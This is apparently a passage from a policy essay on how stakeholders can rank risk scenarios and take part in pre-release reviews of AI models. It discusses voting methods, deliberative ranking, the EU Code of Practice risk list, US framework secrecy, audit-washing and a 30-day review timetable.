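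Another remedy is to give more weight to the people most exposed to a harm. In the example, the ranking by people who stammer would have to count more than twice as much as any other group's to lift D above C, and more than six times as much to put D first. At seven times, the combined ranking would match theirs, even on A, B and C, which concern them no more than anyone else. The organisers could apply the extra weight to D alone, but then they would have to estimate exposure separately for every scenario, before anyone uses the model. They would also have to measure exposure by the risk to each person, because counting the people exposed would again put a small group at a disadvantage.

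A simpler method is a veto that lets any group insist that the testers keep a particular scenario. This protects minorities well, but ten groups could demand ten tests when there is time for six. A veto that let a group remove a scenario would be worse, because the developer's staff could use it to remove the most embarrassing one. A veto over the release itself would let one group hold back a useful model because of a fault that takes an afternoon to fix, and few developers would accept it.

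Reserved tests are probably the best of these remedies for a review that lasts only days, because they limit the work involved and require no estimates. A veto might still suit a few illegal harms, since the decision to check for unlawful discrimination shouldn't depend on how popular the check is.

### Voting on pairs of statements

Few people could carefully rank a hundred scenarios. Pairwise voting is easier because each participant chooses between only two scenarios at a time. Software then combines the votes of many people into a score for each scenario.

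A simple way to score an item is to take the percentage of its contests that it wins. If all four groups in the hospital example judged every pair, A would win 8 of its 12 contests, B 7, C 6 and D 3, for scores of 67, 58, 50 and 25. The numbers of wins match the points in the table, as they always do when everyone judges every pair, so pairwise voting treats minorities no better than points do, although it saves effort. It also hides cycles. With only the original three groups and scenarios, A, B and C would each score 50, which is also the expected score if everyone chose at random.

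The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the best-known use of this method for AI risks. The project, an American non-profit, wanted to know which risks of language models the public would like developers to measure. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond. Over two weeks in June 2023, a sample of 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, voted on possible endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public".

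They voted on 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants, which makes 9,180 possible pairs. The organisers ranked the statements by their ratio of wins to losses. The table gives the five highest scores and two of the lowest, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Score | Could testers use it? |
|---|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and don't rely on it too much | 67 | Only after choosing a product, a user and a measure of overreliance |
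| There is enough regulation | 66 | No |
| AI has controls against falsehoods, hate speech and violence, and refuses harmful questions | 64 | Yes, after splitting it into several scenarios |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 | No, because it names no particular harm |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and developers are open about how it works | 63 | Partly, but it combines two subjects |
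| People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or partners | 37 | Yes, for example in a companion app |
| Regulation goes and AI runs wild | 20 | No |

The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories. The three with the highest average scores were oversight, understanding and governance, all of which concern how to deal with risks. Misuse had the highest average among the categories that describe harms.

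A call for regulation isn't a risk scenario, because it doesn't specify who is harmed or what the model does, and a tester can't run it. Such answers are partly explained by the question's wording, since people were asked what they wanted to ensure, not what they feared. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how Americans wanted companies and governments to behave in 2023 than of which tests they would have put first. Some of the statements could still guide an examination of a company's procedures. For example, an auditor can check whether a developer has a plan to understand the harms of AI tools after their release, which a statement ranked 22nd called for.

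The method also seems to favour vague statements. Hardly anyone objects to AI that helps people, while attachment to a chatbot is a specific problem that most voters had probably never faced. Someone whose brother now talks to a chatbot instead of his friends might have ranked it first, but the overall scores don't show whether any group ranked it first.

Small changes in wording may also affect a statement's rank. A statement about AI spreading misinformation came 8th, and one about its use for disinformation came 35th. Voters may have cared about the difference between false information in general and deliberate lies, but the gap could also be due to wording or chance. Organisers could check this by entering the same scenario twice in different words. If the two versions end up far apart, the ranking isn't precise enough to separate the sixth scenario from the seventh.

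*AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the voting software All Our Ideas, calls the result a "defensible ranking" and points out that participants wrote all of the top five statements. This is a good argument for letting people add to a list, since voters seem to have cared about things that the organisers' 92 statements missed or put less well. But the organisers also removed statements they thought nobody could act on, such as one saying that humanity shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. That makes sense when the aim is to choose tests, but it means the vote can't show how many people would rather not have the model.

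Six participants then talked to OpenAI at a roundtable. One, who used ChatGPT daily, feared that people would stop forming their own opinions, much as drivers with satellite navigation stop learning their way around. She saw this dependence in herself. A group could turn her account into a scenario more easily than the statement that won the vote, because her account describes who is affected, what they do and what they lose.

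OpenAI, which had promised only to respond, replied that it had also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. It mentioned its existing work on the subject and promised research and partnerships in line with the report's recommendations. It didn't name a new test or say that the ranking had changed its plans for any model.

### Ranking before and after discussion

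The voters in this exercise chose between statements without having to discuss them. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began developing a slower method for ranking risks to health, safety and the environment. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that earlier exercises had described risks in very different ways, and that researchers had not assessed whether the rankings were valid or reproducible.

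In the Carnegie Mellon method, experts first define the risks and describe each on a summary sheet. Every sheet covers the same attributes, such as the expected number of deaths and how well scientists understand the risk. The participants then go through several steps:

1. Each person reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
2. Each person ranks the attributes by importance, and the organisers use the answers to calculate a second ranking of the risks.
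3. Participants compare the two rankings and think about why they differ.
4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
5. Each person ranks the risks alone again and is free to depart from the group's ranking.

The third step can reveal a contradiction. Someone who says that deaths matter most but ranks a rarely fatal risk first has to reconsider that priority or the ranking, or find a reason for the ranking that the attributes don't capture.

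In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked risks to the pupils of a fictitious school. Individuals and groups produced similar rankings, even though they didn't always agree on which attributes mattered most. The average correlation between two people's rankings rose from 0.59 before the discussion to 0.86 after it, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement was lower for a set of risks the researchers call high-variance.

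Laypeople's rankings also became more similar. In *Ecological Risk Ranking*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004) asked 23 laypeople to rank ten hazards in a fictional county in the American Midwest. The average correlation between their rankings rose from 0.39 to 0.87. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* describes a repeat in China, where agreement also rose and cultural differences had no substantial effect on how well the method worked.

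People may agree more after a discussion because they have learned something or because they have given in. The risk managers' final private rankings were more strongly associated with the group's ranking than with their own first rankings (coefficients of 0.65 and 0.29 in a statistical model). Among the laypeople the difference was larger, at 0.84 against 0.17. Participants said they were satisfied with the process, but people who gave in might say the same. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some groups more time with the summary sheets instead of a discussion, then comparing how much rankings converge in each kind of group.

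High average agreement can also hide a minority view. Suppose nine people rank ten scenarios identically, and a tenth moves the scenario they ranked last to first place but otherwise keeps their order. The tenth ranking's correlation with each of the others is only 0.45, but the average over all pairs of people is 0.89, slightly higher than in either experiment. A group could therefore report excellent agreement after dropping the scenario that one member ranked first.

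The slower, deliberative method seems to improve people's judgement. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compares it with a nationally representative American survey on homeland security risks and finds that the deliberative rankings were better informed and showed fewer signs of bias. But a survey can represent a country better than a few workshops can.

Reviewers of an unreleased model would have a harder task than the Carnegie Mellon groups. Experts can estimate how many pupils are hurt on school buses each year, but nobody has comparable figures for a new model. The school was also fictional, so no participant had a child there or had to pay for the repairs. Patients, security experts and a developer's staff have their own interests in a review, so an afternoon's discussion may produce less agreement among them.

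The Carnegie Mellon team argues in *2000 Progress Report* (Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck, 2000) that decision-makers should receive a "thick description" that covers the final order, where people agreed and disagreed, and which risks are likely to cause problems. For the hospital, this might be half a page explaining that the three larger groups were tied in a cycle, that A came first only because of the fourth group, and that this group wanted D. A developer who read it could see that testing D might be worth an extra day.

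### How drafters settled the Code's list of risks

The largest recent attempt to agree on a list of AI risks, the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, left the decision to the drafters instead of using an aggregation rule. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote a draft, collected comments and wrote the next one. Participants could argue for or against a risk. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, the survey on the first draft 354 and the survey on the second 336.

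The compulsory list of risks shrank from six to four. The table compares the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025).

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
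| Weapons of mass destruction | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory, except for deliberate misuse | Optional, within a broader risk to non-discrimination |
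| Threats to privacy | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Under the third draft, a company had to consider the optional risks as appropriate, but had to fully assess only those that were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the most advanced capabilities. Moving discrimination to the optional list therefore made it much easier to leave out. The final Code kept the same four compulsory risks.

The drafters said they dropped some risks from the compulsory list to focus it on those specific to the most advanced capabilities, as the AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires. They also said that some of the dropped risks were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act, or other laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, dealt with them better. The second draft had included further criteria for choosing risks, such as whether a developer can assess them.

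CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes both reasons. It argues that the most advanced models are dangerous partly because so many products use them, so a familiar harm such as discrimination can spread much further than before. It also cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers, so in that case the harm seems to grow with the model's abilities.

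CDT also points to gaps in the other laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to products, not to the underlying models, and a company that builds a product can do little about bias in a model it bought. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act don't apply to a developer that only sells its model to other companies.

The drafters' case is strongest for harms that depend mainly on the product. Whether hiring software rejects older applicants, for example, depends on the employer's instructions, which the developer may never learn of. The case is weaker for prejudice against a dialect, because testers can give a model the same job application in two dialects before release and compare its judgements. The drafters' own criterion is whether a developer can assess the risk, which is a reason to include that scenario.

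Torchio and Goodger report that companies opposed strict measures during the drafting and that the US administration tried to influence the talks, while civil society organisations thought even the final Code gave companies too much leeway. They also cite a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to meetings and workshops. They say the criticism over discrimination began with the second draft because it made that risk optional, but the risk was still compulsory in that draft.

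Drafting by experts has advantages over a vote. The drafters could merge two overlapping risks, as they did with AI research and loss of control, whereas voters would have had to choose between them. The drafters also had to give reasons, which CDT could answer point by point. But they didn't say in their explanation how many of the 336 respondents to the second draft wanted discrimination to stay compulsory, or which groups those respondents came from. If the drafters had published separate rankings for companies, researchers and civil society, readers could have seen whose priorities they followed.

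## Which stakeholders can take part, and what they can learn and change

The method's fourth assumption is that the right people have access to the review. That depends on whether they can join, what they can learn about the model and what they can change. If a group isn't invited, no aggregation rule can count its ranking. Someone can also have one kind of access without the others. For example, people who stammer could attend the meeting without knowing whether the new model will answer telephones. The AI Security Institute learns a great deal about the models it tests, but it can't stop a release.

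### Naming the affected groups

Stakeholders are harder to identify for a new general-purpose model than for an existing product such as TikTok, where an auditor can look up who uses the app and then consider who else it affects. A new model has no users before release, but a few weeks later it may have hundreds of millions. Nearly everyone is then a stakeholder, which doesn't help an organiser choose 12 participants. For some of the most exposed groups, the exposure also depends on products that nobody has built yet. For example, people in debt become an affected group when a debt collector builds a telephone agent on the model, and the developer may not learn of that agent until months after the review.

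A random sample doesn't solve this. About one adult in 100 stammers, so a panel of 12 people drawn at random has only an 11 per cent chance of including anyone who does. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten, but those ten would have only 1 per cent of the votes.

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that the difficulty is more fundamental than recruitment. They looked at how developers and researchers had invited people to influence foundation models (models that others can adapt to many tasks), and placed each attempt on a scale from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. Almost all were consultation or inclusion. Anthropic, for example, had 1,000 American adults vote on principles for a model's behaviour and propose their own. Its developers kept the principles with wide agreement and dropped the controversial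 ones, such as those on whether the model should put the individual or the common good first. The participants had no say in whether to build the model or what people could use it for.

Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. The first is that a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control, especially if the law doesn't hold them liable for what happens in other companies' products. The second is that people are experts on their own surroundings, while a foundation model is supposed to work everywhere. This problem would remain even if a university or a government owned the model. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but her experience is of little use in deciding whether a model should value "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions".

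### Taking part in one field at a time

They propose letting people take part closer to the products. Between the model and the products they add a "subfloor", a layer for a whole field such as health care or journalism, which charities, local governments or unions could run. It might hold shared data, audits and rules. Above it is the "surface", the individual product, where the people it affects can help decide whether they want it at all.

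One example is software that listens to a medical consultation and writes the notes. It has to recognise speech in many accents, and a single clinic wouldn't have enough recordings to check this. Patient organisations could pool recordings from their communities and name the risks to audit. An organisation in a mainly Black community might ask midwives which errors would endanger Black mothers. Each hospital could build on that work, test the software with its own patients, and still decide not to use it.

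This makes it much easier to decide whom to invite. Nobody can list every stakeholder of a language model, but for health care, nurses, patients' groups and hospital managers are obvious people to start with. A health body could also write its scenarios once and send them to every developer. Suresh and colleagues' proposal allows for this, because they want developers to respond to problems that people in the other layers raise.

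The proposal's three case studies are hypothetical, so they can't show whether such bodies would find the money or agree among themselves. Some of the worst harms, such as an epidemic, would also affect people in every field, and no association represents everyone at risk. A reviewer could invite groups from the five or six fields where customers used the developer's last model most, reserve a place for a field that isn't on the developer's list, and leave risks such as epidemics to specialists.

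Suresh and colleagues also judge participation mainly by how much power it gives people. A second reason to include the nurse in a review is that she knows things the testers don't. Her knowledge can improve a test even if she has no vote on the release, though Suresh and colleagues would probably still call her role consultation.

### The American framework that few people have seen

Stakeholders who take part in a review need to know what it involves. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 created voluntary government testing of models that are good at hacking, and officials finished the framework for it by 1 August 2026. Three days later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials would keep the details secret from everyone except the companies in the process.

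Twenty-eight organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They argued that the public can't hold a secret process to account, that Congress needs the framework to write laws, and that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them. They accepted that the government may have to withhold some portions for national security, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

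When a coalition wrote a letter asking for the release of the White House AI framework, the White House had shown it to a select group of technology companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that only a few people had seen it and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. The letter's signatories include the National Fair Housing Alliance, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network. Groups like these could write good scenarios about rejected tenants or cloned voices, but they first had to ask to see the framework.

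The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the text of the Trump administration's framework for reviewing AI models before release, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages, but the commentator Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October officials refused to release the remaining 30 records they had found, which total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal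 came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

The officials said they couldn't separate out any part they could release. The exemptions they cited for the framework cover classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged discussions within the government. Some of the seven pages may well help an attacker, but it is harder to believe that all of them would. The exemption for privileged discussions also doesn't depend on whether release would be dangerous.

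Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI with banking, where outside auditors know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is helpful because bank supervisors publish the rules that banks must follow but still keep much of what they find in a particular bank confidential. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar arrangement for AI. The tests would be classified, but developers could tell from a public rule, based on computing power or capability, whether the government would review their model.

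That would satisfy a developer, but a hospital's managers would also want to know whether the tests include attacks on anything like a hospital. The government could publish a list of the kinds of target its tests cover without describing any of the attacks.

### Britain's access to American models

Secrecy can also exclude professional testers. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep them from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies".

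The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision, though The Straits Times said neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to questions about it. A month later, the institute was testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The institute has government backing and staff who can keep secrets, yet a request from another government was apparently enough to deny it access for several weeks. A patients' association would have much less bargaining power. The episode also bears on a dispute over whether the American framework is voluntary in practice. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Protect Democracy says the executive branch is nevertheless choosing which companies can release their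 products, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" licensing. The text of the order supports the first view. But if companies held models back from Britain because officials asked them to, a voluntary process can come close to a compulsory one, and outsiders would have even more reason to want access to its rules.

### Taking part without seeing the model

Stakeholders can contribute a lot without access to the model. To rank risk scenarios, a nurse needs to know that the model can work unattended for a day and operate a computer, but she doesn't need its weights or the details of a flaw it found in a hospital's software.

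A developer could give a stakeholder such as a pharmacist a short capability briefing that describes what the model can do that its predecessor couldn't, the products the company expects first and the safeguards it plans. The main problem is that the developer writes the briefing, and may leave out an embarrassing ability or exaggerate an impressive one shortly before a launch. An outside evaluator who has used the model could check the text. A pharmacist would probably also learn more from a 20-minute recording of the model at work than from two pages of description.

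Some scenarios can't be discussed properly without dangerous details. For these, a few representatives could pass background checks, sign confidentiality agreements and see the test results. This arrangement suits scenarios about biological weapons and cyberattacks. But a cleared patient representative can't ask patients what they think of what she has read. The checks may also take months, and they may exclude people whose experience would be useful, such as someone with a conviction for fraud who knows how fraudsters choose their victims.

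A standing panel would keep the same members for several releases. They would learn to read test results, and nobody would have to recruit them again for each release. They might also grow fond of the company's staff or start to think like them. Replacing a third of the members each year would reduce that risk, and so would having someone other than the developer appoint and pay them.

People don't need confidential information to write risk scenarios before the model exists. Hundreds of people could therefore take part, including those who would never sign a confidentiality agreement. However, any list written this early will miss harms that depend on an ability nobody expected.

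These forms work best together. A large open group could write and rank scenarios once a year. A standing panel of about 12 people, including some from that group, could receive the briefing and update the ranking for each model. Two or three panel members with clearance could review the results that the others can't see.

### Audit-washing and participation-washing

Even well-informed stakeholders may change nothing. One danger is audit-washing, which Meßmer and Degeling designed their procedure to prevent. For example, a company whose model passed a test for rude language could truthfully announce that the model had been through an independent safety audit.

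In participation-washing, a company invites a group to a workshop, thanks it in the report and does what it had already planned. Suresh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation, drawing on earlier work by Mona Sloane and colleagues. In "participation as work", a company trains a model on people's data without getting their consent or paying them. "Participation as consultation" includes one-off focus groups about users' preferences. In "participation as justice", a community has a lasting relationship with the developers and helps decide whether anyone should build the system.

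A single afternoon of ranking scenarios is consultation. It can be worthwhile, as long as nobody describes it as more than that. A company would mislead people by citing it as evidence that patients approved the model.

The Digital Services Act only encourages platforms to consult people, so a platform that consults very few may still comply. Auditors who mainly check whether an assessment exists are unlikely to ask what a focus group changed. But outsiders have other ways to examine a platform. The Act lets vetted researchers request access to platform data, and anyone can open an account and see what the platform shows them. If TikTok ignored a youth group's warning about self-harm videos, the group could count the videos itself. If an AI developer ignored a group's warning before releasing a model, the group would have no public outputs to examine.

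Reviewers can track stakeholders' influence on testing by keeping two lists. Before seeing the stakeholders' ranking, the testers list the six tests they would run. Afterwards, they list the six they did run, with a reason for each change. If two of the six are different, the stakeholders changed a third of the tests. If the lists are identical for three releases in a row, either the stakeholders agree with the testers or the testers are ignoring them, and the reasons should show which. A third column could record what the developer did about each result, because a new test that changes no decision costs more than consultation but gives stakeholders no more influence. OpenAI's reply to the 2023 public vote named no new test, so it would have left the columns empty.

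Meßmer and Degeling expect a documented process to reduce doubts about whether audits by companies and their contractors are independent. It probably would, but the company still writes the documents. The panel should keep its own copy of both lists and be free to publish any parts without dangerous details.

### Who explores risks and who sets thresholds

Research on AI audits suggests where stakeholders tend to lose their influence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system fits into its surroundings. Such an audit might examine how doctors use a hospital's diagnostic software when deciding which patients to see first. The review covers 58 documents, selected from 4,259 found in searches in late 2024.

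Developers had a significant role in 47 per cent of these documents, experts in the field of use in 45 per cent and end-users in 40 per cent. Policymakers appeared in 17 per cent and managers in 10 per cent. About two-thirds of the documents described audits in which people in several roles shared oversight, and it often wasn't clear who led the work or was accountable for the result.

Many kinds of people helped explore risks, for instance by answering questions about what might go wrong. Developers or experts in the field, who had the technical access or background to set the thresholds, usually decided whether a suspected risk was real and serious. These experts can be people who do the work every day. In one audit of software that screens families for a child welfare agency, the agency's workers could accept or override the software's risk scores.

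These figures mostly describe plans rather than practice, since 66 per cent of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Only 29 per cent deal with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, and healthcare is the most common application. Even so, a pre-deployment review would probably end up with the same division of labour, in which stakeholders write the scenarios and the developer's staff decide what counts as a pass.

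Leaving thresholds to the experts gives them too much say. Setting a threshold requires judging both what a test can detect and how much harm people should have to accept. The first is a technical question, but the second is a question of values, and testers are no better than parents at answering it.

Parents reviewing the pharmacy's chat assistant may say that the only acceptable rate of wrong doses is zero, which no test can prove. But the testers can tell them how much testing each threshold would take, so that they can choose one knowing what they would give up for it. By the same arithmetic as for the companion app, a limit of one wrong answer in 100 takes about 300 questions without an error, one in 1,000 about 3,000, and one in 10,000 about 30,000. Even 30,000 questions may be practical here, because a program can compare the doses with a table. For the companion app, where two people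 have to read every reply, that many would take weeks.

The experts could still veto thresholds that a test can't measure, but they could no longer decide alone that 4 per cent is good enough.

### A timetable for a 30-day review

Suppose a developer gives reviewers 30 days with a finished model, the longest period the American order provides for. That is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 deemed suitable for most evaluations under the EU's Code. The durations in this timetable are illustrative.

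| When | Stakeholders | Testers and developer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 months before access | Groups from several fields write scenarios separately | Testers help to make the scenarios testable |
| 3 months before | Groups rank the scenarios and agree on thresholds, reserved tests and a rule for revising the order | Testers estimate what each test would cost |
| Last 2 months before | Panel members sign agreements and finish any background checks | Testers build the tests and try them on an older model |
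| Days 1 to 3 | The panel hears the capability briefing (2 hours) and updates the ranking (4 hours) | Testers check their access and run quick, broad tests |
| Days 4 to 13 | One member answers testers' questions by telephone | Testers run the first half of the tests |
| Day 14 | The panel revises the order (2 hours) | Testers present interim results |
| Days 15 to 23 | One member stays on call | Testers run the other half and repeat unclear tests |
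| Days 24 to 26 | The panel reads the results and writes comments (8 hours) | Testers finish their report |
| Days 27 to 30 | The panel receives a written reply | The developer decides on release, delay or new safeguards |

The four panel sessions take 16 hours per member and fit within the 30 days because they consist of reading, talking and choosing. Methods that involve finding people or waiting for them don't fit. The citizens' workshop in Kashiwa-no-ha ran from May to September, and the three rounds of the 2025 Delphi study took three months. The public vote on AI risks lasted only two weeks, so it could in theory fit, but its results would arrive halfway through testing. A four-week study of a companion app would take 28 of the 30 days, not counting recruitment.

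The timetable's main weakness is that it leaves little time for repairs. If a test on day 22 shows that the model recommends dangerous doses in Somali, the developer can perhaps add a filter by day 30. If the developer has to retrain the model, it will need to be tested again, and the last four days won't be enough. The group should therefore agree in advance which results would delay the release, because otherwise the developer will respond to a bad result late in the month with whatever repair is quickest.

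The AI Security Institute had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. When a review is that short, nearly everything has to happen before the model arrives. The panel could still hear a briefing on the first morning and take a call on the second evening, but its ranking would otherwise have to be final already.

### Leaks, delay and cost

A developer could reasonably worry about leaks. Suppose each person who hears the briefing has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 6 per cent with 12 people and 39 per cent with 100. This is a good reason to keep the briefed panel small, but it hardly justifies having no panel, since the hundreds of people who write scenarios beforehand have nothing to leak. A rival would like to know the release date and the list of new abilities, but leaking those would do far less damage than leaking instructions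 for an attack, which the briefing wouldn't contain.

The review adds little delay if the preparation is done before the model is ready, because in the timetable, testers keep working while the panel meets. A bad result can still hold up the release, but a developer who objects to that is objecting to the review itself. The fear of losing customers to a less careful rival is more reasonable, and only a rule that applies to both companies would address it.

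If 12 panel members each spend 40 hours on a review, including preparation, and receive $100 an hour, the developer pays them $48,000. Organisers, interpreters and travel might bring the total to $300,000. That is 0.06 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which the strictest duties of California's SB 53 begin. The expense would be a greater burden for a small developer, which could share a panel and a list of scenarios with others. The testers' time is scarcer than money. Reserving two tests out of six uses a third of it, and if those tests find nothing, the company's specialists will say, sometimes correctly, that they could have used the days better.

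Suresh and colleagues add that companies are reluctant because working with advocacy groups can expose them to public criticism and to regulators, and because there can be disputes over intellectual property. A contract can settle who owns a scenario, but the exposure is harder to avoid, since a panel that does its job will probably embarrass the developer at some point. A company that sets up a panel voluntarily takes that risk alone while its competitors' faults stay private, so developers have a good reason to wait until a law requires all of them to set one up.
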